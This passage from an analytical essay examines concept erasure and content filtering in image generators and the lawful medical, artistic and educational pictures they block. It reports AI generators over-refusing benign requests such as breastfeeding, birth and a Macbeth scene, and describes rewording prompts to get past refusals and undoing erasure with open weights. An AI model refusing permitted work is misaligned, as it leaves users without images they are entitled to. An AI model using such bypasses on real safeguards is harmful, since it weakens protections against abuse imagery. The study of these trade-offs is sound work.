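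Some of the best results come from methods that work during generation. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) removed almost all nudity from the I2P pictures and improved the FID on ordinary captions from 14.0 to 12.2. The method in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* changes only the parts of a picture where it detects a problem, steering a "naked body" towards a "clothed person". On the 79 prompts on which RECE often failed, only 1.3% of its pictures lacked a recognisable person.

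Saha and colleagues found similar side effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, so the problem isn't limited to version 1.4. *SACE* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that its method preserved harmless prompts on Infinity, a newer model that does not use diffusion. After the researchers erased a cartoon character, the model could still draw Donald Duck and "a lovely cartoon mouse". That is a good test of precision for cartoons, but a medical illustrator would want similar tests with a clothed patient, a bare foot and a surgical scar.

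Methods that work during generation also lack the main advantage of erasure, since users of an open-weight model can leave out the added guidance. A developer who wants the protection in the weights has to judge spillover by the results of methods that change the weights, such as the 55% that Bui and colleagues achieved.

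## Blocked medical, artistic and educational images

Researchers mostly measure spillover with prompts they chose themselves, such as cars and cats. Doctors, artists and teachers have lost pictures they wanted, but nearly always to filters and refusals rather than to concept erasure. Social media companies use detectors to find and remove posted pictures. Companies that host image generators refuse some prompts and discard some finished pictures. Both kinds of company can reverse a mistake, because the removed picture still exists or the model can still make the blocked one.

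These mistakes show who needs such pictures and which lawful ones software misclassifies as unlawful, but not how often a model with a concept erased would fail the same people. For a broad concept like nudity, they probably understate how often that would happen, because a detector that wrongly blocks a third of artistic nudes still allows the rest, while a model with nudity fully erased can't generate any.

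### A cancer post and a sick toddler

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of breast cancer. It combined photographs of symptoms, some showing bare nipples, with text explaining what to look for. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* acknowledges that the company's automated systems removed it for breaking the rules on adult nudity, which already made an exception for breast cancer awareness.

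The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review its moderation decisions independently. Facebook, as Meta then called itself, restored the post after the Board took the case. The Board ruled against the removal on 28 January 2021, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It recommended that Facebook tell users when software has moderated their posts, let them appeal to a human in certain cases, get better at detecting text on pictures, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals.

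This user had printed the context on the picture, and the software still failed to detect it. Better software could fix that particular mistake, but Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) records that the Board referred back to its earlier advice on text detection and audits in a later case about a post on breast self-examination.

Google made a more damaging mistake in February 2021. A San Francisco father, who has given his name only as Mark, photographed a swelling on his toddler's genitals because a nurse wanted the doctor to see it before a video appointment. Gizmodo reports that the doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered, but Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. He lost his emails, contacts, phone plan and photographs of his son's first years. According to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe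 into innocent father*, police investigated him for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google rejected his appeal. A New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes a Houston father who also lost his account over pictures that a paediatrician had requested.

Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* counts over a million reports and about 270,000 account suspensions in six months. The company attributes its "incredibly low false positive rate" to matching uploads against confirmed abuse images. This is reassuring for copies of known images. Mark's photographs were new and could not have been among the confirmed images, so an error rate for new photographs would be more useful.

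Mark's case is poor evidence about what medicine loses when a generator can't produce certain images. The doctor needed to see that particular boy's symptoms, so a generated picture could not have replaced the photographs.

### Asking a generator for a patient

Teachers and illustrators have more use for generated images of patients. Dermatology students learn largely by looking at pictures of disease. *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether DALL-E could supply them, notes that real photographs are not always available, can compromise patients' privacy, and have long been scarce for darker skin. *Using AI Text-to-Image Generation to Create Novel Illustrations for Medical Education* also cites growing concern about confidentiality as a reason for interest in image generators.

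In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) report the broadest test of what generators refuse. They gave 161 prompts to each of five systems: three from Stability AI, plus Midjourney and DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing). Most of the prompts asked for a realistic picture of a person in a stigmatized situation. The systems blocked or restricted about 24% of the 805 attempts.

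All six prompts about illness, including AIDS, leprosy and psoriasis, ran into some restriction on at least one system. Every system except Midjourney refused to draw a breastfeeding baby. None produced a correct picture of a person giving birth, though DALL-E 3 returned two incorrect ones. The researchers looked for sensitive subjects and did not repeat the prompts to check whether results varied, so the 24% is not an estimate for ordinary requests. Still, the systems blocked pictures that a midwife might want for an antenatal class.

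Slightly different wording or a different service can get round these refusals. *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* describes a test in which DALL-E 3 and Midjourney each made 100 pictures of psoriasis. The researchers had to ask for "an example of psoriasis" because content restrictions sometimes blocked plainer wording. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, another team wanted photographs of patients' faces for 14 diseases. They left out ChatGPT, Gemini and Stable Diffusion because company rules prohibited pictures of patients. Bing's generator was one of the four they could use. If Bing was still running DALL-E 3, the team could use OpenAI's model through Microsoft but not through OpenAI itself.

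Refusals can also disappear over time. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), which tests how well AI models interpret medical evidence, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate clinical photographs. The researchers revised the prompts, supplied reference pictures and marked where edits should go until one to three board-certified physicians had approved each question. Even the much older DALL-E 2 produced pictures for all 12 childhood skin conditions in *Exploring the Potential of DALL-E 2 in Pediatric Dermatology*. Image generators therefore do not generally block medical prompts, and refusals are concentrated in subjects such as breastfeeding and birth.

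All of this is evidence that the models could make many of the pictures their owners refused to supply. An engineer who erases a concept tries to remove that ability, and the user can't get it back by switching to another company's website.

A chatbot can also refuse a request and still help the user. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* describes a case in which ChatGPT declined to make a picture that presented alcohol in pregnancy as safe, offered to help with a campaign against misinformation, and asked about the user's goals and audience. The refusal was justified, and a health worker could still have got something useful from the exchange. A model with the concept erased typically returns a different picture without explaining why.

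### Nudity detectors and art

Many artists depend on social media to find an audience. For *Exposed or Erased*, Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024) interviewed 14 visual artists after platforms had removed their work or made it harder to find. The artists said this had affected them professionally, financially and emotionally, and had also affected their art. Museums have also had images blocked. Facebook blocked a museum's prehistoric figure, according to *Censored, from the Archives*, a timeline by Don't Delete Art, which campaigns against such removals. Facebook later apologised and said that it makes "an exception for statues".

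The campaigners also gave researchers 143 contemporary works, by almost 80 artists, that platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three publicly available detectors on these works, on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and on 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They then tried CLIP, a model that compares pictures with words.

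| Detector | Censored contemporary art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with ten labels | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

The first column overstates the problem for art in general, because platforms had already objected to every work in it. Private Detector flagged less art than the other two detectors mainly because it flags less of everything, including pornography. Only five of the contemporary works were flagged as unsafe by all three. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes on WikiArt more often than male ones. Zinaida Serebriakova painted under 2% of the WikiArt nudes but 11 of the 81 that all three detectors flagged.

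Riccio and colleagues retrained the detectors on more examples of art and pornography. All three then classified the WikiArt and Reddit images well, but each still flagged about 40% of the contemporary works. The researchers concluded that visual information might not be enough to separate this art from pornography.

Their own results with CLIP complicate that conclusion. CLIP did much better on the art without using the works' titles, captions or exhibition history. It only compared each picture with ten general labels, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Adult Material", so better software can evidently extract more from the pixels than the older detectors did. But CLIP also missed about 17% of the pornography, compared with about 4% for NudeNet, so some of the improvement came from being less likely to classify any image as pornographic.

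These detectors also influence research on changing models. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) presents a way to suppress unsafe pictures in generators such as FLUX.1-dev and assesses it with NudeNet. On one set of 107 prompts, the number of pictures counted as unsafe fell from 80 to 16. As with the cancer leaflet, a generator that could no longer produce nudes like the 143 censored works would probably score better. The 34.7% doesn't apply exactly here, though, because Riccio and colleagues labelled whole pictures instead of counting body parts.

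Some safety researchers deliberately choose an overbroad target. *Ethical-Lens*, a framework for making open-source generators safer, classes pictures "displaying nudity or sexual innuendos" as inappropriate, which, read literally, includes pictures of the Venus de Milo.

### The word "nude"

The five generators that Riccio and colleagues tested seemed to react to the word "nude" more than to nudity itself. All of them refused every prompt containing that word or a related one, including requests for a new version of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. When prompts avoided such words, the Stability AI systems and Midjourney sometimes drew nudes after Botticelli, Titian or Michelangelo. DALL-E 3 was stricter and restricted 83% of the prompts about artistic nudity in some way.

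Keyword filters favour users who know how they work over those who innocently type a blocked word. A teacher who types "nude" gets no image, while an artist who knows to ask for "The Birth of Venus" instead may get a naked goddess.

Users may also stop requesting images that could get their accounts suspended. Riccio and colleagues found Midjourney hard to test because repeated forbidden prompts could get them banned, and *Advancing Innovation in Medical Presentations*, a guide for medical teachers, warns that disturbing content may lead to account suspension. A teacher with years of work in an account has good reason to avoid borderline requests, and refusal rates don't include prompts that users never submit.

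Artists sometimes have the opposite problem and get nudity they didn't ask for. *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (de Groote and Riccio, 2026) describes ten artists and other creative workers using Stable Diffusion 3. One asked for a gay man and kept getting bare, muscular torsos, even after specifying "fully clothed". He finally got clothes by setting the scene in the mountains. Another found that gay couples kissing came out nude, while straight couples came out clothed. Suppressing nudity would have helped both of them, as well as many other users who don't want naked pictures, but a setting that users could turn off would also provide this benefit.

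### Lessons about sex, bodies and war

In the 2024 test, all five generators accepted a request for "a classical anatomy study" but rejected one for "an educational book on the history of nude art". DALL-E 3 would not draw a Nazi official or a fascist president, images a history teacher might need for a worksheet, but it did not restrict requests for a communist dictator.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of refusals. It contains 4,600 benign prompts that sound harmful and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories that include sexual content, violence, self-harm and copyright. To make the benign prompts, the team had a language model turn harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, the model wrote new prompts. The team then filtered out harmful results, checked samples by hand, and discarded prompts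 that another model, Chameleon, refused too rarely. Because the benign prompts were chosen to trigger refusals, a typical user would meet far fewer refusals than OVERT's rates suggest.

Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on 1,800 of the benign prompts and on the harmful set. In the table, a safe response to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a harmless picture.

| System | Benign sexual-content prompts refused | Harmful sexual-content prompts refused | All benign prompts refused | Safe responses to all harmful prompts |
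|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, for developers | 34.0% | 98.5% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100.0% | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% | 2.0% | 19.5% |

They report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Ranking the five systems by the averages above gives only 0.7, so the published figure presumably uses results for separate groups of categories. Some of the correlation may then reflect subjects that make every system more cautious, rather than a trade-off within each system between safety and accepting harmless requests.

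The sexual-content results suggest that models can refuse fewer benign prompts without letting through many more harmful ones. Imagen 3 and the developers' version of DALL-E 3 both refused almost every harmful prompt, but Imagen 3 refused twice as many benign ones. Overall, the developers' version of DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% of benign prompts and the ChatGPT version refused 51.7%, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to stricter filters in ChatGPT.

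ChatGPT and FLUX1.1-Pro refused more of the benign prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. A request for a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling failed, while a request for a realistic version succeeded. FLUX1.1-Pro also refused 86.5% of the benign prompts about violence, a set that included a request for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger.

The team had a language model rewrite prompts, either by adding a purpose such as education or by replacing sensitive words. Refusals of benign sexual-content prompts fell from 36.5% to 7% with ChatGPT, but only from 68% to 50.5% with Imagen 3. Rewriting changed the meaning of about a third of the prompts.

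OVERT provides less evidence about the contested pictures than its size suggests. Its benign prompts must lead to pictures "suitable for a general audience", which may well exclude the cancer leaflet and the life-drawing handout. Its definition of harmful sexual content leaves out sex education, so lessons can count as benign, but the published examples show a school nurse with pamphlets and a teenager in a library, neither of which requires nudity. If Imagen 3 refused 68% of prompts in a category with such mild examples, it would probably refuse an even larger share of requests for a labelled diagram of how to put on a condom, though the study didn't test such requests.

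Cheng and colleagues did not test models with erased concepts. They left out methods that change the model because these usually address only one problem at a time. Their measure would also work poorly for such models because it counts a refusal only if the system returns no picture or a blacked-out one. If a model responded to every request for a breast examination with a picture of a woman in a jumper, the measure would record no over-refusal.

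### Refusals in 2026

Newer generators differ as much as the older ones did. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes published in September, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 failed on 44% of prompts about race and 29.9% of those about religion. It repeatedly refused a neutral prompt about "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which could easily come from a geography lesson.

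GPT Image 2 does make some odd refusals, such as rejecting a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive storytelling, calls such filters overzealous. Neither study measured requests for medical or artistic nudes, so neither shows whether such images have become easier to get.

Researchers have also begun to use OVERT to check new safeguards. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) presents a method that stops unsafe requests early in generation, and tests it for over-refusal on OVERT's 1,800-prompt version. If such testing becomes standard practice, developers will learn how often their safeguards block a picture of a nurse with pamphlets, but may never find out whether they block the leaflet itself.

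### Photographs, archives and specialist models

Developers can reply that a blocked user should get the picture somewhere else. Riccio and colleagues found that each of their 161 prompts brought up thousands of results in Google's image search, where users can turn off the filter for explicit pictures. A good substitute does reduce what a blocked user loses.

This reply works best for pictures that have to be real. A class on the Vietnam War should see Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, which Facebook removed in 2016 and restored after protests. A generated version would be worthless as evidence and possibly misleading. For the history of war and atrocity, wrongful removal from archives and platforms is a much greater danger than a generator's inability to produce such images. Art teachers are also reasonably well served, since they can use nudes from museum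 collections and life models, but an artist whose medium is the generator has no close substitute.

Generated images are harder to replace in medicine. A photograph found through a search belongs to someone else, and the patient in it may never have agreed to appear in a leaflet. The charity could find a volunteer, but she would have to accept that strangers may copy a photograph of her breast indefinitely, whereas a generated picture need not show any real woman. Archives also contain too few pictures of darker skin, but generators can reproduce that gap. The psoriasis researchers had to write special instructions to try to make DALL-E 3's patients reflect the American population.

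Specialist models can fill some of these needs. Chartier, Watt and colleagues (2021) trained *BreastGAN* on photographs of one surgeon's patients before and after breast augmentation, so that future patients could preview a likely result. *Doctor Approved* (2025) describes a generator of skin disease pictures that improves with feedback from experts and AI. Such models can be more accurate than general ones, and a hospital can control who uses them. But each covers a narrow subject, so BreastGAN would be no use for a leaflet about dimpled skin. Building one also takes patient records and technical skill.

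Some of the blocked medical pictures would have been poor anyway. *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* (Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested popular generators on surgical diagrams and expected the results to be inadequate for patients. The guide for medical teachers said in 2024 that the available tools could not yet make complex medical pictures. Losing an inaccurate diagram does little harm and may even protect a patient. But in 2026 physicians approved the clinical photographs that Gemini 3 Pro Image helped to make. As generators improve, blocking useful medical pictures does more harm.

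The substitutes also favour large institutions. A hospital with engineers could take an erased open-weight model and train it on its own photographs until it could draw breasts again. A small charity would have to pay a photographer, find a volunteer or print the leaflet without the picture.

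## Narrower erasure and decisions made in context

The charity would need no substitute if developers could block the office fake and still allow the leaflet. Some researchers try to erase only a combination of concepts from the model and keep each individual concept. Others leave the model unchanged and judge each request as it arrives. How well either approach can work depends on which legally relevant facts the system receives.

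### Erasing a combination and keeping its parts

Pictures of children are normally harmless, and so are pictures of wine, but a developer may not want pictures of children drinking wine. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, present CoGFD, a method for erasing only the combination. One language model lists other combinations with the same theme, such as boys drinking beer, and breaks each into its parts. A second language model checks the list for errors. The engineer then fine-tunes the image generator to reduce this quantity:

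α exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

Here m is the unwanted combination and c₁ to cₖ are its parts. D measures how far the altered model's noise predictions have moved from the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Moving the predictions for "kids drink wine" shrinks the first term, while moving those for "kids" or "wine" enlarges the second.

Nie and colleagues compare predictions only early in generation, when the main shapes form. Erasure lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 33.1 to 22.4 for the combinations but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for their parts. They also erased pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch, and then asked for the same objects in other styles. A classifier recognised the object in 93.7% of these pictures, down from 98.8% before erasure. The figure was 87.3% with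 UCE and 47.5% with ESD.

That precision would suit a law that prohibits a combination anyone can recognise in the picture. The obvious example is children and sexual conduct, which is close to the category Justice White defined in *Ferber*, though Nie and colleagues did not test that combination. The office fake doesn't fit because the combination would have to be "nudity" and "a real person who did not agree", and such people don't share a recognisable appearance.

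Even erasing only a combination of concepts can block legitimate images. The team's ten test themes include pregnant women smoking, child labour, and Muslims drinking alcohol. A midwife might want a picture of a pregnant woman smoking for an anti-smoking poster, and a history teacher might want one of child labour for a lesson on Victorian factories. Some people may make pictures of Muslims drinking as an insult, but some Muslims do drink, and a novelist might want an illustration of one.

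An engineer also has to anticipate the theme. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tested 13 image generators on 51 pairs of concepts that they considered harmless apart and harmful together. FLUX.1 avoided a harmful picture on only 1.57% of the prompts. Some weaker models seemed safer mainly because they failed to draw both concepts. Safety filters, a specially trained detector and concept erasure all failed on unfamiliar pairs. One of the team's examples is a syringe with white powder, which suggests drug use, but a hospital pharmacist might need the same picture for a training manual.

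### Why models combine what they learned separately

Leaving a combination out of the training data does not reliably stop a model from drawing it. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained models on photographs of faces labelled by gender, hair colour and whether the person was smiling. The training data covered only four of the eight possible combinations. A diffusion model that had learned from unsmiling blonde women and smiling black-haired men could draw an unsmiling blond man, but a model that assembles pictures from a fixed vocabulary of visual pieces produced a badly distorted one.

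The team changed one component of the models at a time. The ability to combine concepts depended mainly on whether a model learned to predict continuous quantities, as diffusion models do, or to choose from a fixed list. It also depended on complete labels. In a simpler test with coloured shapes, combining typically failed if the training labels left out each attribute a tenth of the time.

Bradley (2025) offers a partial explanation in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, which tests whether models can draw more objects than any of their training pictures contained. In the models that could, the prediction for each part of the picture depended on only a few pixels and a few parts of the request. Such a model can build an unfamiliar scene from familiar pieces. The models that failed lacked this local dependence, and one of them succeeded once Bradley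 imposed it.

This ability lets a charity get a picture that no photographer has taken. It also means that a model may still be able to produce abuse images after a developer removes every one from the training data, if it learned about children from some pictures and about adult sexual content from others.

### Keeping children and adult sexual content apart

The child-safety nonprofit Thorn and its partner All Tech Is Human therefore recommend separating the two kinds of picture. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), Thorn asks developers of open models to make their best efforts not to train a model on both. Thorn (2024) reports that nine companies, including Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to the guide's broader principles. One of them, Meta (2024), qualified its commitment with the words "to be applied as appropriate". Eighteen months later, in *Safety by Design*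 (2025), Thorn still described the combining of concepts as a real risk and called on more companies to address it.

A developer who follows the recommendation has to give up one set of pictures. The guide defines adult sexual content as material that is pornographic or mainly shows explicit sexual acts, and it warns that the definition depends heavily on context. Under this definition, a developer could keep clinical photographs and life drawings. But Private Detector, one of the tools the guide lists for this job, both flagged art and missed pornography in the test by Riccio and colleagues.

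The alternative is to remove images of children from the training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse images. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children in the data, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. The team concluded that current filtering gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to models with open weights. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when a prompt asked for a woman or a mother.

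Almost nobody has a lawful need for the forbidden combination, so even a modest reduction in harm could justify losing some other pictures. Which pictures to give up should depend on what the model is for. For example, a generator for schoolbook illustrations needs to be able to depict children but not pornography.

### Classifiers that apply a written policy

A company that runs its own generator can check each finished picture against written rules. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built classifiers that take a picture and a policy in ordinary English. The policy has nine categories, each with a list of things a picture should not contain and a list of things it can. The classifier rates the picture safe or unsafe, names a category and gives a reason. A company can change the rules by moving a line from one list to the other, without retraining anything.

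The larger version scored 90.8% for accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe pictures, compared with 72.9% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o. It also classified pictures by whether they broke the rules, not only by what they showed. Of 1.3 million photographs, it assigned 36,000 to the category for weapons and drugs but marked only 11,000 of those as violations.

To test how flexibly classifiers handle exceptions, Helff and colleagues took pictures that broke a rule and declared the whole category permitted. A classifier that passes this test would let a hospital switch off the rule on nudity. But the test doesn't show whether the classifier can distinguish a medical nude from a pornographic one while the rule is on, which limits the results' relevance to the law.

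The default policy does little to help with that distinction. It prohibits visible genitalia, a category in which it includes an exposed breast or nipple, but allows "educational content and general information on the human body". A diagram of a breast examination fits both the prohibition and the allowance. The policy accepts artistic nudity only without visible genitalia, so an image of the Venus de Milo would break the rule because the statue's breasts are bare.

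The reported scores imply that the classifier flags about 91.4% of unsafe pictures and 9.7% of safe ones. Suppose that "unsafe" meant "unlawful", and that 30 of 1,000 requests would lead to an unlawful picture. The classifier would miss about three of these and block about 94 lawful pictures. With H as the harm of an unlawful picture and V as the value of a lawful one, the total losses would be:

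| Harm of an unlawful picture | Allow everything | Block everything | Use the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = V | 30V | 970V | 97V |
| H = 9V | 270V | 970V | 117V |
| H = 99V | 2,970V | 970V | 350V |

The classifier is the best of the three options when H is between about 3.4 and 340 times V. Below that range it blocks too many harmless pictures to be worth using, and above it even three missed pictures do too much damage. The range covers many disputes about nudity. But the calculation assumes that unlawful pictures look different from lawful ones, and a classifier that receives only the picture and the policy has no information about whether the woman in it consented.

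The smaller version takes 0.075 seconds per image on one processor, so about 500 processors running continuously could check 4 billion images a week. That would cost far less than the $400 million a week estimated earlier for human reviewers, so the number of images does little to justify a crude rule.

### Checking and rewriting prompts

Other systems act on the prompt, before the generator draws anything. VALOR is one, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026 by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*. It runs four checks:

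- A word check compares the prompt with a list of blocked terms.
- A meaning check measures how similar the prompt is to a set of unsafe phrases.
- A value check searches for combinations that offend social norms, such as pole dancing in Congress.
- An intention check analyses the grammar of sentences such as "naked running is forbidden", which a generator may illustrate with a naked runner because it can't draw a prohibition.

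If any check flags the prompt, a language model rewrites it and the generator draws the new version. If the picture still fails a safety check, the system tries again in a safer style, such as an illustration.

None of the four checks covers why the user wants the picture. The intention check, despite its name, concerns ambiguous sentences. The published rewriting instructions require the language model to remove all nudity and avoid the word "nude", and they list no medical exception. If VALOR flagged the request for the cancer leaflet, the charity would probably get a picture of a clothed woman, much as it would from a model with nudity erased. A cartoonist who wanted politicians pole dancing in Congress would also get a tamer picture, although the First Amendment protects political satire.

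VALOR has two advantages over erasure. It causes little spillover, because prompts that pass its checks reach an unaltered generator. On ordinary captions, its CLIP score was 24.65, the same as unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4's, while the erasure method MACE scored 22.28. VALOR's instructions are also plain text, so an employee could add a medical exception in an afternoon.

The quality of VALOR's decisions depends on the language model it uses. On a set of prompts with ambiguous intentions, it missed about a third of those it should have caught when it used the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, but 2% or fewer when it used Llama 3.2. The language models added about 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt, which most users would tolerate.

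### Exceptions in developers' own rules

Large developers already include exceptions based on purpose in their policies. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but lets the company make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ruled out erotica in its 2025 versions except in suitable contexts, such as science, history, news and creative work. It prohibited sexual content involving minors outright.

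Google's ban depends first on the purpose of the content, as does the British offence of possessing extreme pornography. OpenAI's depends first on the kind of content and then on the context. Both seem to allow the cancer leaflet, but a user can't rely on these exceptions the way a defendant relies on a statute, because Google says only that it may make them and no independent judge decides whether a refusal was justified.

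A written exception also has to be built into the software that decides whether to generate an image. Google's Imagen 3 refused most of OVERT's harmless prompts about sexual subjects. Pictures like the one of the school nurse with pamphlets should not need an exception at all.

### Verified adults and professionals

A service can learn some facts, such as a user's age, only by asking for proof. Age was the fact that mattered in *Ginsberg v. New York*, the case of the 16-year-old magazine buyer, so an age check suits a service that wants to offer legal pornography to adults. It does not protect the office worker, because the colleague who makes the fake is also an adult.

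Proof of a profession is better evidence of purpose, though still indirect. The medical exemption in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Canada's defence for images of children both depend on what a person does, not on their job. A doctor can harass a colleague, and a charity volunteer with no medical licence can have a good reason to want a picture of a breast. A service that verified organisations as well as individuals would exclude fewer people with legitimate reasons, but an art student working alone would still have no credentials to submit.

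Even so, verification can change a decision that the prompt alone would not. When H is 99V, the threshold for blocking a group is one unlawful request in 100. A stated medical purpose doesn't bring a group below that threshold because it is too easy to fake. But if only three in 1,000 nudity requests from verified clinics are unlawful, compared with 30 in 1,000 from anonymous accounts, the service should allow the clinics' requests and block the others.

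The company would not need a separate model for each group. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to suppress a concept for one request at a time by editing the numerical form of the prompt. The method uses a database of word meanings to determine, for example, that suppressing "mammal" should affect a poodle but not a baseball bat. On a benchmark of how often such specific examples of a suppressed concept still appear, it scored 10.0 (lower is better), compared with 29.5 for Semantic Surgery, the earlier method it builds on. Because the model's weights stay the same, a service could suppress nudity for anonymous accounts and leave it available to a clinic.

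### A request for a breast self-examination diagram

Suppose the charity now asks for a four-step diagram that shows readers how to check their breasts for lumps. Nobody has run this comparison, so the results below are predictions based on how each system works.

| System | Information it uses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Model with "nudity" erased | The prompt, with the response fixed in advance | A clothed woman, or a diagram with no visible breast |
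| Model with a narrow combination erased, such as children and sexual conduct | The prompt, with the response fixed in advance | The diagram |
| Keyword filter | Individual words | A refusal if "breast" is on the list |
| Output filter based on NudeNet | The finished picture | A block if it detects an exposed breast |
| VALOR as published | The prompt and the finished picture | The diagram if no check flags it, otherwise a clothed or abstract version |
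| LlavaGuard with its default policy | The finished picture and the policy | Unclear, because two lines of the policy conflict |
| Hosted service that combines several checks | The conversation, uploads, account and finished picture | The diagram |

The hosted service in the last row could find a good deal of evidence in the charity's favour. The user has spent the session drafting a leaflet and has not uploaded a photograph or named anyone. The finished picture shows no recognisable person. If this evidence were not enough, the service could offer a line drawing, which teaches the technique just as well as a photorealistic picture. If another user uploaded a colleague's photograph and asked for the same four poses, the service should refuse, whatever medical purpose he gave.

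The service still wouldn't know where the diagram would end up, and Bogen and colleagues are right that no technical method alone can control that. Where it ends up matters little in this case, because the diagram shows no identifiable woman whom it could humiliate.

### Feigned purposes, privacy and inconsistent answers

Offering a line drawing also limits the harm from users who lie about their purpose. A labelled diagram gives an honest nurse almost everything she needs, but it is of little use to someone who invents a medical purpose to get pornography. This works less well for a dermatologist who needs realistic images of skin, so a service might reserve photorealistic nudity for verified accounts.

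The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. A service that weighs context has to process the conversation, and a woman who asks how to examine a lump may be revealing that she has found one. Verifying that users are professionals ties such requests to their names. Google's treatment of Mark, the father who photographed his sick son, shows what can happen when a company misreads medical material and knows whose it is. A service could limit the risk by using only the current session and deleting it afterwards, but it would lose the history that might distinguish a nurse from a persistent harasser. A model running on the user's own computer does not have to send the conversation to anyone.

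Systems that exercise judgement will also treat similar requests differently. LlavaGuard's accuracy fell from 93.9% on clear cases to 87.8% on borderline ones, where users most need a reliable answer. Its explanations may not help much with an appeal. The classifier learned from explanations that another model wrote after receiving the correct rating, so it may have learned to justify a rating rather than report what led to it. People agreed with 88% of its ratings but only 81% of its explanations.

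Jurors also disagree about borderline pictures, and the law deals with this partly through appeals. A company can offer a similar review, as Meta did when it restored the Brazilian breast cancer post. Review isn't possible when a concept has been erased from a model, because no one makes a decision about the individual picture.

### When anyone can download the weights

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without classifiers, prompt checks, account verification or run-time methods such as the one by Dai and colleagues. For an open-weight model, changing the weights or the training data may therefore be the only realistic protection.

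The protection is still partial, because a determined person can often restore an erased concept or switch to an older model. Creţu and colleagues also found that people with the weights could undo the effect of filtering the training data. Erasure mostly stops people who give up easily, but some of them could do serious harm. Thorn points out that schoolchildren use generated sexual images to bully other children, and a teenager acting on an impulse may not look for a second model. However, the charity may also give up quickly because it has no engineer.

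If erasure prevents only a tenth of the harm because most abusers find another way, an H of 99V falls to 9.9V and the threshold for blocking rises from 1% to about 9%. Requests for nudity in general could easily fall below that threshold, but requests for realistic pictures of children in sexual acts would be far above it, so erasing that combination is worthwhile even if it stops only one abuser in ten.

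A developer could therefore release weights with a few gravely harmful combinations of concepts erased, and offer contested pictures, such as medical nudes, through a hosted service that considers context. Some hospitals would not want to send patients' details to that service. The developer could give them a fuller set of weights under contract, but one leaked copy could make those weights available to everyone. That risk is easier to accept for a specialist model that can draw skin conditions and little else.

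## Laws that apply to the model itself

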